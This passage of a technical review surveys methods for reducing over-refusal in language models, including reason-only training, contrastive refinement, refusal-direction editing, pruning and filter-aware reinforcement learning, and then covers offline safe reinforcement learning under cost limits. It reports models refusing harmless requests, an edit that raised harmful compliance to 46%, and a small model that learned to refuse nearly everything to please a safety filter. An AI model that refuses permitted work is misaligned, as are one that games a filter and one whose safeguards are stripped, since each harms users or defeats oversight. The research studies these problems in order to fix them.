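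A plausible explanation is that if every response to a harmful request starts the same way, each training example raises the probability of the same first few words. The model then needs only a rough cue, such as an alarming word, for when to produce them. To give a reason that fits the request, it has to use more of the request's content. Consistent with this, reasons that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") led Llama to answer 80% of the safe prompts, compared with 66% for reasons that mentioned only "this kind of behavior". The more specific reasons also slightly raised compliance with harmful requests, from 2–3% to 4–5%.

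The researchers also deliberately created a false cue. They trained models on responses that gave reasons, but added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. For "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%. With only 50 test requests per word, one drop could be chance, but it happened for all five words in all four models. The training requests were the same each time, so changing the wording of a fifth of the responses was enough to tie refusal to a word.

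Training on reasons alone isn't a complete method for building a chatbot. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 85% of the safe prompts while complying with 7% of the AdvBench prompts. A response that gives only a reason may also leave users unsure whether the model has refused. Putting the refusal statement after the reason would make the refusal clear while keeping most of the benefit.

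### Separating requests before refusal training

Another approach is to limit how much training a model to refuse one request makes it refuse others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes over-refusal to K, the degree to which training on one prompt affects the model's output on another. K is high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous. Refusals can also spread to plainly innocent requests. Partway through training, Qwen2.5 1.5B's probability of refusing ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

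The proposed remedy, the extra stage mentioned earlier, is contrastive refinement. It compares the hidden states of 250 safe and 500 harmful prompts at a middle layer of the model, using a similarity score from −1 to 1. Training pulls the hidden states of two prompts of the same kind together if their similarity is below 0.75, and pushes those of a safe and a harmful prompt apart if their similarity is above 0.25.

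The push is stronger for pairs that are harder to tell apart. A safe and a harmful prompt with a similarity of 0.85 get a weight of 0.60, while a pair with a similarity of 0.35 gets 0.10. The layers after the chosen one stay fixed during this stage, which is followed by ordinary refusal training.

After both stages, Qwen2.5 7B answered 71% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 34% with refusal training alone, and Llama 3 8B answered 85%, up from 59%. The share of harmful prompts that got a safe response fell only from 95% to 94% for Qwen and from 93% to 91% for Llama.

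Contrastive refinement therefore still uses borderline-looking prompts, but it helped much more than adding the same 250 prompts to ordinary training. The number of harmful prompts in the extra stage also mattered. The researchers tested this on PHTest, another set of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts. With the 250 safe prompts fixed, the small Qwen model answered 80% of PHTest when the stage used 250 harmful prompts, 86% with 500, and 82% with 1,250. The researchers suggest that too few harmful prompts give poor coverage, while too many outweigh the safe ones.

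The stage took less than a minute of computing time, compared with about 20 minutes for refusal training, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, from 45% to 39%.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tries to prove that making hidden states less similar must lower K, but one step uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The better evidence is that K fell when the researchers measured it on 25 prompts of each kind. The paper also gives two OR-Bench scores, 83% and 93%, for what appears to be the same small Qwen model, so the smaller differences it reports deserve little weight.

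### Editing a trained model

One way to change a finished model without retraining it is to weaken a refusal direction, the pattern in the hidden states that separates refused requests from answered ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmless prompts that sound dangerous to look for a direction specific to mistaken refusals. The direction they found overlapped with the one for correct refusals, so removing it from Llama 2 7B raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. When they took out the overlap before removing the direction, compliance was only 3.1%.

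Pruning removes small components of the model's weights. *ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targeted components that lead the model to represent surface-dangerous requests as harmful, locating them with 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 200 surface-dangerous prompts. With all three groups, the pruned Llama 2 7B answered 73% of hard OR-Bench prompts and refused 98.5% of AdvBench. Without the surface-dangerous group, it answered 90.5% of the OR-Bench prompts but refused only 79.5% of AdvBench.

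Such edits could improve discrimination or only make the model less cautious. The table gives d′ and c, calculated from the published rates. Every row uses harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and the pruning rows average results across four sets of benign prompts.

| Model, edit and benign test | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, hard OR-Bench | 97% | 85.2% | 0.84 | −1.46 |
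| With direction removed | 95% | 34.4% | 2.05 | −0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, OKTest | 97% | 41% | 2.11 | −0.83 |
| With direction removed | 95% | 35% | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B, four sets | 96% | 50.8% | 1.73 | −0.89 |
| After pruning | 94% | 15.5% | 2.57 | −0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four sets | 92% | 11.0% | 2.63 | −0.09 |
| After pruning | 88% | 7.8% | 2.59 | 0.12 |

Removing the direction greatly improved discrimination on OR-Bench, the source of the prompts Wang and colleagues had used to find that direction. It made the model slightly less cautious on OKTest, a different set of harmless prompts, but no better at discriminating. Pruning improved discrimination in Llama 2, which had refused half of the benign prompts before pruning, but only moved the boundary in Qwen2.5, which had refused far fewer. Each JailbreakBench rate is based on 100 requests, so small differences in d′ could be due to chance.

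Strengthening a refusal direction also seems to affect where the boundary falls more than how well the model separates harmful requests from benign ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found 11 directions in each of three models, for refusals of requests ranging from hate speech to questions with missing information. They tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Better separation would have meant more refusals of the harmful prompts and fewer of the benign ones.

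Instead, both rates rose as the directions became stronger. At the main settings reported, most rates were above 90%, too high to show whether the models distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones. Less extreme cases were no better. With the direction for incomplete requests, Llama 3 8B refused 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models worded their refusals.

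### Keeping outputs away from a filter's boundary

When a separate filter checks a model's responses, the developer can train the model to avoid responses that the filter finds hard to judge. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, call this Boundary Guidance. Let z be the filter's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe, u the response's usefulness, and λ the cost of blocking a safe response. If an unsafe response does one unit of harm, the expected value of a response is

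- u − z if the filter lets it through
- −λ(1 − z) if the filter blocks it

Suppose u and λ are both 1 and the filter blocks responses from z = 0.5 upwards. A response with z = 0.05 is worth 0.95, and one with z = 0.45 is worth 0.55. Just past the threshold, at z = 0.55, the value drops to −0.45 because the filter blocks a response that has a 45% chance of being safe. At z = 0.95, the value rises to −0.05. Training a model only to get past the filter can leave many responses just below the threshold, where mistakes are common.

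Ball and Haupt used reinforcement learning with a reward of u + z when z is at least 0.5 and u − z when it is lower, where u is a usefulness score from a separate model. For equally useful responses, the reward is u + 1 if the filter rates the response as certainly unsafe (z = 1) and only u if it rates the response as certainly safe (z = 0). The usefulness score and a penalty for drifting from the original model therefore have to keep the model from learning to write plainly harmful text.

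The training set had 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safety training), 3,000 ordinary Alpaca requests and 880 harmful questions. It included no separate set of borderline benign requests. GPT-4.1 then rated responses to 1,000 new prompts from the same sources for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harmfulness (0 to 3). The filter was in place before and after training.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
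|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in the smallest Qwen model and in Gemma, and its changes in the other two models were small enough to be chance.

When Ball and Haupt left out the usefulness score, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest began refusing almost everything and its helpfulness fell to 1.40. Refusing is an easy way to produce text that the filter confidently classifies as safe. In another version of the method, they rewarded clearly unsafe responses to unsafe prompts, expecting the filter to catch them. It missed too many, and harmfulness in the 14B model rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

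In the earlier one-dimensional model, the expected error rate was proportional to the density of deployment cases near the threshold divided by the density of training examples there. Adding borderline examples raises the training density, whereas Boundary Guidance is meant to lower the deployment density. Ball and Haupt didn't report how many responses fell near the threshold before and after training, so this explanation of how the method works is untested. The method also can't correct mistakes that the filter makes confidently.

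### Choosing a remedy

If a model has a high d′ but makes mostly one kind of mistake, its boundary is misplaced. The easiest fix is to change the system prompt, though a developer with access to the weights can also adjust the strength of a refusal direction. Either change will usually reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, and it tends to move the boundary for every subject at once. If a model is too strict about medication but too lenient about elections, the developer needs training examples for each subject, such as boundary pairs.

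The boundary is blurred when verdicts change between runs or between rewordings of the same request. The developer should first check that labels near the boundary are consistent, since a model trained on conflicting labels will learn to be uncertain there. Always choosing the most probable next word would stop most variation between runs, but not between rewordings. No one has tested whether reason-only training or contrastive refinement makes verdicts more stable under rewording. If a filter makes the final decision, Boundary Guidance may help by keeping more responses out of the blurred region.

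A model that refuses the question about killing a Python process but answers politely worded harmful requests is relying on the wrong cue, and making it more or less cautious would only reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Replacing stock refusals with specific reasons is a sensible first step because it needs no new requests. If the problem persists, the developer can add trigger-matched benign data or a contrastive stage, each of which used about 250 benign prompts in the experiments. If retraining isn't possible, pruning is worth trying on a model that refuses as many harmless requests as Llama 2 did, but the Qwen2.5 results suggest that it would do little for a model that already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well.

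## Keeping to a cost limit learned from a fixed dataset

A chatbot developer who runs short of borderline requests can write more, but in offline safe reinforcement learning the data are fixed. The learner has a set of trajectories, each recording the states, actions, rewards and costs of one episode. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, state the learner's task in three parts. Leaving out their discounting of later rewards and costs, it is to find the policy π that will

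maximise E[R(τ)]

subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ and D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

Here R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and total cost of a trajectory τ, κ is the cost limit, and π_β is the policy that generated the data. D is the KL divergence between the new policy and π_β, and ε is the maximum allowed divergence. The cost limit applies only on average, so a policy meets a limit of 10 if half of its episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 20.

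### Borderline trajectories

The cost limit κ applies to a trajectory's total cost, so the boundary separates whole trajectories rather than single states. Near-threshold density is therefore the fraction of trajectories whose total cost falls in a narrow range around κ, divided by the width of that range.

A borderline trajectory doesn't need a human labeller, because adding up its recorded costs shows which side of the limit it is on. Learning a policy that keeps new episodes within the limit is harder. The boundary's placement is therefore the policy's average cost relative to the limit, κ. A policy that averages more than κ is too permissive, and one that gives up reward to stay far below κ is too cautious.

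Suppose a dataset contains six trajectories, A to F, with costs of 0, 2, 5, 9, 13 and 30 and rewards of 30, 45, 60, 65, 80 and 95. If the cost limit is 10, the best permitted trajectory is D, with a reward of 65, and the best one over the limit is F, with 95. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) subtract the second reward from the first, which gives −30 here, and use the result as a rough measure of difficulty. When it is negative, breaking the limit brings a higher reward, and the best permitted policy probably lies close to the limit. When Liu, Guo and colleagues removed the high-reward trajectories above the limit from their datasets, even ordinary methods that ignored cost became much safer.

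A common approach to the constrained problem adds a penalty for each unit of cost and raises the penalty while the policy's estimated cost is above κ. Liu and colleagues explain that this is fragile offline because the estimate comes from trajectories that other policies generated, so it is often biased. If every reward estimate is 2 too high, the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the learner compares estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 and the cost estimate is 2 too low, a policy that really costs 12 appears to meet it. If the estimate is 2 too high, the learner gives up reward by keeping the true cost to 8.

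CPQ, a method that treats actions missing from the data as unsafe, was tested on five simulated robot tasks. It was too cautious on three, where its cost was close to zero, and not cautious enough on the other two, where its cost was about four and ten times the limit.

### Conditioning on a target cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to choose actions without estimating a policy's cost. It uses the same kind of network as a language model, but its sequences consist of states, actions and two targets. During training, the targets at each step are the reward and cost that the trajectory accumulated from then on, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from them.

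At deployment, the operator chooses initial targets, for example a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. The software subtracts each reward and cost from its target as it occurs, so a cost of 3 lowers the cost target to 7. *CORMA* (2026), which deals with several constraints, describes the same procedure for the traditional CDT. The operator can change the limit without retraining the model.

With an initial cost target of 10, the most relevant training examples are the trajectories that cost about 10 in total, and there may be few of them. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute many of CDT's violations to this scarcity. In the example, only D and perhaps E are close. More trajectories match later in an episode, since F also has a remaining cost of 10 once it has incurred 20. By then, though, F may be in situations that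 a careful policy would never reach.

More near-limit trajectories wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the model copies them imperfectly. Suppose the limit is 10, and the model's average cost differs from that of the trajectories it copies by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A model that copies trajectories costing 10 will exceed the limit half the time, while one that copies trajectories costing 7 will exceed it about 7% of the time.

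Su and colleagues give an example from a simplified driving task with a penalty for speeds above 10. A model trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. Their method, which also learned from slower driving, held a steady speed within the limit.

Besides near-limit trajectories, CDT trains on relabelled copies of the best safe ones, to prepare it for impossible combinations of targets. In the example, no trajectory earns a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, so the method can add a copy of D with those labels. The model then learns to respond to an impossible request with the best safe behaviour available. Without these copies, CDT's average cost on the five robot tasks rose from 0.72 to 1.54 times the limit, while its reward increased only slightly.

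### Relabelling every safe trajectory

Boundary-to-Region (B2R), the method that Su and colleagues propose, extends this relabelling to all the safe data. It first drops every trajectory that costs more than κ. It then adds the same amount to every cost label in each remaining trajectory, so that the first label equals κ:

Ĉ′ₜ = Ĉₜ + (κ − C(τ))

Here Ĉₜ is the cost still to come at step t, and Ĉ′ₜ is the new label. The states, actions and rewards stay as they were. With κ = 10, the six trajectories become:

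| Trajectory | Reward | Cost | Added to each label | First label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 65 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 13 | dropped | – | – |
| F | 95 | 30 | dropped | – | – |

The last step is to train the same kind of model on A to D and deploy it with an initial cost target of 10.

The relabelling changes the cost label from the cost still to come, which is the trajectory's total cost minus the cost already incurred, to the remaining budget, which is κ minus the cost already incurred. Once C has incurred a cost of 3, its original label is 2 and its new one is 7. At deployment, the software also computes the remaining budget, starting from κ = 10 and subtracting each cost. The original labels match this budget only for trajectories whose total cost is exactly 10.

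Since all four trajectories now start with the same cost label, the reward target determines which one the model imitates. It imitates D when the target is 65 and A when the target is 30. No trajectory in the safe data has a reward of 80, so the operator still has to choose a realistic target.

B2R doesn't create any behaviour near the limit. If D were missing, the best remaining example would be C, which earns 60 and uses only half of the budget. A shortage of near-limit trajectories should therefore mainly reduce B2R's reward, whereas it can push CDT over the limit.

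Su and colleagues also present a theorem on how often B2R exceeds the limit. It assumes that the model predicts costs accurately and plans to stay below κ by a margin. Even then, the proof shows only that the cost probably stays below κ plus half a safety margin, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the limit.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most comparisons of these methods use DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues built from over 75,000 trajectories across 38 simulated tasks (*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 tasks, such as steering a robot to a goal around hazards. BulletSafetyGym supplies eight, in which robots run or circle within boundaries, and MetaDrive supplies nine driving tasks.

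Liu and colleagues built the DSRL datasets by training policies under different cost limits and recording their behaviour, so that the data would cover a wide range of costs. They then removed trajectories from crowded regions of the plot of reward against cost. Costs are probably spread more evenly in these datasets than in the log of a working robot, which rarely comes close to its limit. Results on DSRL may therefore understate the problem of scarce data near the limit.

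The datasets still differ in how much safe, rewarding behaviour they contain. In AntVelocity, which limits a walking robot's speed, CDT, B2R and even plain imitation of the safe trajectories earned about 98% of the best recorded reward within the limit. In CarCircle2, none of the eight methods that Su and colleagues compared met the limit. They attribute B2R's failure there to the data, in which high reward comes with high cost and too few examples show the precise control needed to stay inside the boundary.

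DSRL also includes filters that thin out the data, remove trajectories within chosen ranges of cost and reward, or relabel some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. Removing only the trajectories with costs just below κ would directly test the effect of data density near the threshold. The main comparisons of B2R and trajectory classification (described below) used the unfiltered datasets.

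The table gives average rewards, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest recorded for the task, and average costs as multiples of the limit. The trajectory classification figures come from Gong and colleagues, and the rest come from Su and colleagues. Each task's result is averaged over three cost limits, so "over the limit" means an average cost above 1.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | SafetyGymnasium: reward, cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
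|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating safe trajectories | 7 of 38 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 17 of 38 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| Trajectory classification | 4 of 38 | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| B2R | 3 of 38 | 0.42, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.62 |

Dropping the unsafe trajectories seems to account for much of the safety, since just imitating the rest kept 31 tasks within the limit. B2R kept four more within it and earned more reward, especially in driving. Relabelling also matters, because when Su and colleagues left it out of B2R, cost rose on nearly all of the nine tasks they tested and often exceeded the limit, while reward stayed the same.

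A simpler fix is to give CDT a stricter target than the real limit. Su and colleagues tried targets of 70%, 80% and 90% of κ on four tasks. On two of them, CDT with the best of these targets did about as well as B2R. But on one driving task, CDT's cost stayed at 1.85 to 1.97 times the limit whatever the target. The paper's main comparison reports only 0.75 for CDT on that same task, so these results can be unstable.

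### When safe trajectories are scarce

Su and colleagues tested how much safe data B2R needs by retraining it on random samples of the safe trajectories for four tasks, with κ = 10. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Share of safe data | BallCircle | DroneCircle | Driving, easy road | Driving, medium road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59, 2.50 | 0.37, 2.37 | 0.60, 0.27 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.61, 0.88 | 0.44, 0.78 | 0.66, 0.63 | 0.43, 2.57 |
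| 50% | 0.64, 0.80 | 0.53, 0.26 | 0.59, 0.00 | 0.42, 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.34 | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.75, 0.06 |

Su and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, which fits the results on BallCircle and DroneCircle down to 20% of the data. At 5%, both policies had costs more than twice the limit. On the medium road, halving the data cut the reward from 0.75 to 0.42, and with 20% of the data the policy's cost was 2.57 times the limit. With 5%, the cost was within the limit again, so some of these differences are probably noise from using only three training runs.

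So too little safe data can lead to either kind of error, even when every training trajectory met the limit. A model trained on few trajectories is more likely to make mistakes that put it in unfamiliar states, where it has no safe example to follow. The experiment thinned out all the safe trajectories equally, so it can't show the effect of a shortage only near the limit.

### Generating the missing trajectories

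When the data contain very few safe and rewarding trajectories, a learner can try to generate some. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the requirement that the new policy stay close to the recorded behaviour. This requirement pulls the policy over the cost limit when the recorded behaviour is mostly unsafe but rewarding (a "tempting" dataset), and towards low reward when it is mostly safe but unrewarding (a "conservative" dataset).

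Giving more weight to the better trajectories helped when the data covered the full range of costs and rewards, but not when the dataset was tempting, because weighting can't add trajectories that the dataset lacks.

OASIS instead trains a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of states. The model learns from short segments of recorded trajectories, each labelled with its reward and cost. To generate a new segment, OASIS gives the model a recorded state to start from, a target cost based on κ, and a target reward chosen from the range in the data. A second model fills in the actions that lead from each state to the next, and two more predict the rewards and costs. BCQ-Lag, an ordinary offline safe learner, then trains on the generated data.

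Yao and colleagues tested this on tempting datasets for six robot tasks, with a cost limit of 20. When trained on the original data, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on all six tasks, with costs from 1.96 to 5.19 times the limit. CDT exceeded it on five. With the generated data, BCQ-Lag's average cost was within the limit on all six.

On two tasks, the average costs were 0.79 and 0.89, but the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.54 and 0.59, large enough that at least one run on each task must have exceeded the limit. OASIS also gave up a lot of reward on one of these tasks, DroneRun, where it earned 0.13.

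OASIS is the only method here that can add trajectories near the limit. But a model trained on the original data predicts the cost labels for these new trajectories, and its predictions are probably least reliable where that data was sparse. If the limit is between 19 and 23, a trajectory labelled 19 with a true cost of 23 teaches the learner to break it.

Su and colleagues report a higher average reward for B2R than for OASIS over the six tasks, 0.63 against 0.55. But their OASIS figures are identical to those Yao and colleagues obtained on the tempting datasets, while they trained B2R on DSRL's fuller data. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better on the same data.

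### Learning from good and bad trajectories

B2R learns nothing from the trajectories it drops, whereas Gong and colleagues use such trajectories as examples of what to avoid. Their method, trajectory classification, marks the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable. It marks every trajectory above the cost limit as undesirable, along with some of the safe trajectories with the lowest rewards.

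For the BulletSafetyGym tasks, they marked the top half of the safe trajectories as desirable and none of the safe ones as undesirable. In the example, C and D are then desirable, E and F are undesirable, and A and B are left out. The SafetyGymnasium settings would make A and B undesirable too.

The method first trains a reference policy to imitate the whole dataset. It then trains the new policy so that a score is high for desirable trajectories and low for undesirable ones:

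ψ(τ) = α Σₜ γᵗ log[π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

The score is positive when the new policy π makes the recorded actions aₜ more probable, on balance, than the reference policy π_ref. The discount γ gives later steps less weight, and α scales the score.

This method gives every trajectory over the limit the same weight, so E, at a cost of 13, counts as much as F, at a cost of 30. Gong and colleagues chose this because they want the policy to avoid all unsafe outcomes equally. As a result, a trajectory costing 9.9 and an almost identical one costing 10.1 can get opposite labels. The policy could learn from such pairs exactly which actions make the difference, much as models do from boundary pairs in refusal training. But if a random bump caused the extra cost, the policy would learn to avoid good actions. Gong and colleagues didn't test near-limit trajectories separately.

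Marking more safe trajectories as desirable lowered cost and left reward about the same on AntCircle, but lowered both cost and reward on a driving task. Training only on undesirable trajectories gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because the policy had nothing to imitate.

The reference policy also matters for safety in some tasks. When Gong and colleagues replaced it with one that gives every action equal probability, the average cost on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks rose from 0.52 to 0.99 times the limit. Nearly all of that increase came from AntCircle, where cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73 times the limit.

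### Violation or lost reward?

On DSRL, methods that train on trajectories from both sides of the cost limit without marking the unsafe ones as undesirable tend to exceed the limit. CDT exceeded it on 17 tasks, and imitating the whole dataset produced average costs two to three times the limit in all three task groups. Methods that drop unsafe trajectories or mark them as undesirable exceed the limit much less often, but they can earn less reward.

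B2R usually gives up little reward. CDT stayed within the limit on 14 of the 29 robot tasks, where it earned more than B2R on ten, the same on two and slightly less on two. The largest gap was on SwimmerVelocity, where CDT earned 0.66 at a cost of 0.96 times the limit and B2R earned 0.49 at a cost of 0.46 times the limit. In driving, B2R earned more than CDT on all seven tasks where CDT stayed within the limit, so learning from lower-cost trajectories doesn't always make a policy too cautious.

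Lowering the cost limit leaves fewer safe examples in the dataset. Su and colleagues compared B2R with FISOR, a stricter method designed to avoid any violation, at limits of 5 for some tasks and 10 for others. Both methods met the limit on all six tasks, and B2R earned more reward on each, including 0.60 to FISOR's 0.34 on BallCircle. But B2R's average cost was 0.98 times the limit on BallCircle and 0.99 times on AntVelocity, which leaves almost no room for error, while FISOR's was zero on both.

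The likely direction of error therefore depends on which trajectories are missing. If the dataset has many low-cost, safe trajectories but few near the limit, a method like B2R should mostly lose reward. If safe trajectories of every kind are scarce, it can exceed the limit, as it did with 5% of the data on BallCircle and DroneCircle.

An operator should test a policy at the exact limit it will have to meet, because a policy whose cost is acceptable on average over several limits can still exceed one of them. On the easy road with sparse traffic, B2R's cost averaged 0.70 times the limit over the three limits, which counts as safe under the benchmark. When Su and colleagues reported the limits separately, the cost was 0.26 times the limit at 10 and 0.81 times at 40, but 1.08 times at 20.

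## Learning the edge of the safe states from few near-failures

A limit on total cost is no use when a single violation means a crash. The boundary must then separate the feasible states, where a violation can still be avoided, from those where it can't.

If the earlier car, heading for a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 48 metres to stop. That distance from the wall is the edge of the feasible states at that speed. Drivers usually brake much sooner. If the log contains cars that stopped in time after braking from 70 metres or more, and one that crashed after braking from 20, an edge anywhere between 20 and 70 metres fits the data. The midpoint rule would put it at 45 metres, which is slightly too permissive.

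### The worst-case value

Let h(s) again measure how far a state s is from violating the constraint, with values above zero counting as violations. The worst-case value of a state is the highest h that the system will reach from there under the best possible policy:

V_h(s) = min over policies π of [max over times t of h(sₜ)], starting from s₀ = s

The feasible set contains every state with V_h(s) ≤ 0. If h is minus the distance to the wall in metres, the car at 60 metres has a V_h of about −12, because hard braking would stop it 12 metres short of the wall. A crash in the log doesn't mean the starting state was infeasible, since another driver might have braked in time.

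Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced FISOR, which estimates V_h from recorded data, in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They explain that they didn't require an expected future cost of zero because a network's estimates are rarely exact. Cost is never negative, so every feasible state has an expected cost of exactly zero. V_h takes values on both sides of zero, so small errors matter only for states near the edge.

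FISOR repeatedly applies this update to the recorded steps:

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

Q_h(s, a) is the worst-case value after taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. A discount γ slightly below 1 makes the updates converge to a single answer.

In principle, V_h(s′) is the lowest Q_h among all possible actions in s′. But the network can greatly underestimate Q_h for actions missing from the data, and taking the minimum would select those underestimates. FISOR therefore fits V_h only to recorded actions, using reversed expectile regression, which penalizes V_h more for being above an action's Q_h than for being below it. This pulls V_h towards the Q_h values of the safest recorded actions.

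The policy then pursues reward in feasible states, using only actions with Q_h ≤ 0, and tries to minimise violations in infeasible ones. FOCAL, proposed in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, estimates V_h in the same way, but at each step it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a positive Q_h and takes the one left with the highest predicted reward. If none are left, it takes the least hazardous candidate.

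FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the cost limit on all 26 DSRL tasks in the FOCAL experiments. FOCAL had a higher average reward than FISOR on the two groups of robot tasks (0.47 against 0.33, and 0.54 against 0.39) and about the same on the driving tasks. The limit allowed an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, so a policy could stay within it and still commit some violations.

FOCAL also made mistakes on both sides of the edge. Violations occurred on three of the five tasks in its accuracy check, and on those three it had classed its action as feasible at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before a violation. Some of these apparent mistakes may have been correct classifications followed by a bad action. Across all five tasks, it classed 9% to 32% of the steps with no later violation as infeasible.

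### How label values place the edge

When the log contains only a flag for violations, the developer has to choose values for h. FOCAL follows FISOR in using −1 for a safe state and +25 for a violation. Suppose a regression averages over a group of similar states, and a share p of them led to a violation. The average is then

25p − (1 − p)

This is positive when p is above 1/26, so the regression would classify the whole group as infeasible once more than 1 in 26 violates. With labels of −1 and +1, more than half would have to violate.

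The 1 in 26 rule is a simplification. FOCAL fits Q_h by ordinary averaging, but then fits V_h with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that favour the safer actions. If the recorded actions in a state had Q_h values of either −1 or 25, V_h would become positive only when more than about 26% of them had a value of 25. The rule also leaves out the effect of the learner's own estimates on later updates.

The simple rule still shows why sparse data make the edge unstable. In a group of fewer than 26 records, a single violation makes the average positive. Suppose 2% of cases in a group lead to a violation, so the rule should class the group as feasible. A log with 20 such cases has a 33% chance of containing at least one violation, and the learner would then class the whole group as infeasible. If the true share is 10%, a log with ten cases has a 35% chance of containing no violations, and the learner would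 then wrongly class the group as feasible.

The label values also affect how early the learner recognises an unavoidable violation. If every policy leads to a violation exactly k steps later, the update above settles on

V_h = 26 · γᵏ − 1

With FOCAL's γ of 0.99, this value is positive for violations up to 324 steps away. Beyond that, the learner would class a state as feasible even though a violation is unavoidable. If the violation label were +1, the limit would be 68 steps.

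In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise discounted values because the values can shrink as the horizon grows, and the threshold for feasibility may then lose its exact meaning. Their alternative, MoViL, replaces the values with repeated yes-or-no classification.

MoViL starts with the set of all states that aren't violations. In each round, a recorded step counts as a success if it involves no violation and ends in a state still in the set. MoViL keeps a state only if the estimated share of successful steps from that state reaches a chosen minimum. After k rounds, the set approximates the states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps.

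The minimum share directly controls where the edge falls, but it also makes the result depend on how often the recorded drivers acted safely. If the minimum is 10%, and only 5% of drivers who were 50 metres from the wall at 100 kilometres an hour braked hard enough, MoViL could exclude that state even though braking would have prevented a crash.

MoViL never restores a state it wrongly excludes, though it can still remove a wrongly kept state in a later round. A wrong exclusion can also spread, because steps that lead to the excluded state no longer count as successes. Wang and Zhang therefore never exclude a recorded state that is followed by at least k violation-free steps in the log. This protects recorded near-misses, but not necessarily similar states missing from the log. On each of 17 DSRL tasks, MoViL met the average cost limit, and it had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

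### Training without the most costly trajectories

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* includes a test with data that cover less of the boundary. For three tasks in which a robot incurs a cost for moving too fast, the researchers kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost and retrained FOCAL on them.

| Task | Trajectories kept | Their average cost | Reward, all data | Reward, reduced data |
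|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 449 | 10.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| HopperVelocity | 448 | 18.87 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 499 | 10.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

FOCAL erred towards caution on the tasks tested. It stayed within the limit on every one, with an average cost of zero, but generally earned less.

The reduced datasets still contained violations. Trajectories with no cost made up less than 3% of the original datasets, and the average cost of the trajectories kept was above the limit of 10 on all three tasks. The filter removed the trajectories with the worst violations and may have left many brief, slight ones, which are useful for locating the edge. The experiment therefore tests training on data with reduced coverage, not on data without near-failures.

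Keeping only the lowest-cost fifth of the trajectories also left less data, which could lower the reward by itself. Of the three tasks, the researchers tried random subsets only on HalfCheetahVelocity. A random quarter of its trajectories gave a reward of 0.90, so choosing the lowest-cost fifth did no extra harm there. For the other two tasks, nobody has separated the effect of having less data from that of losing the high-cost trajectories.

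### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

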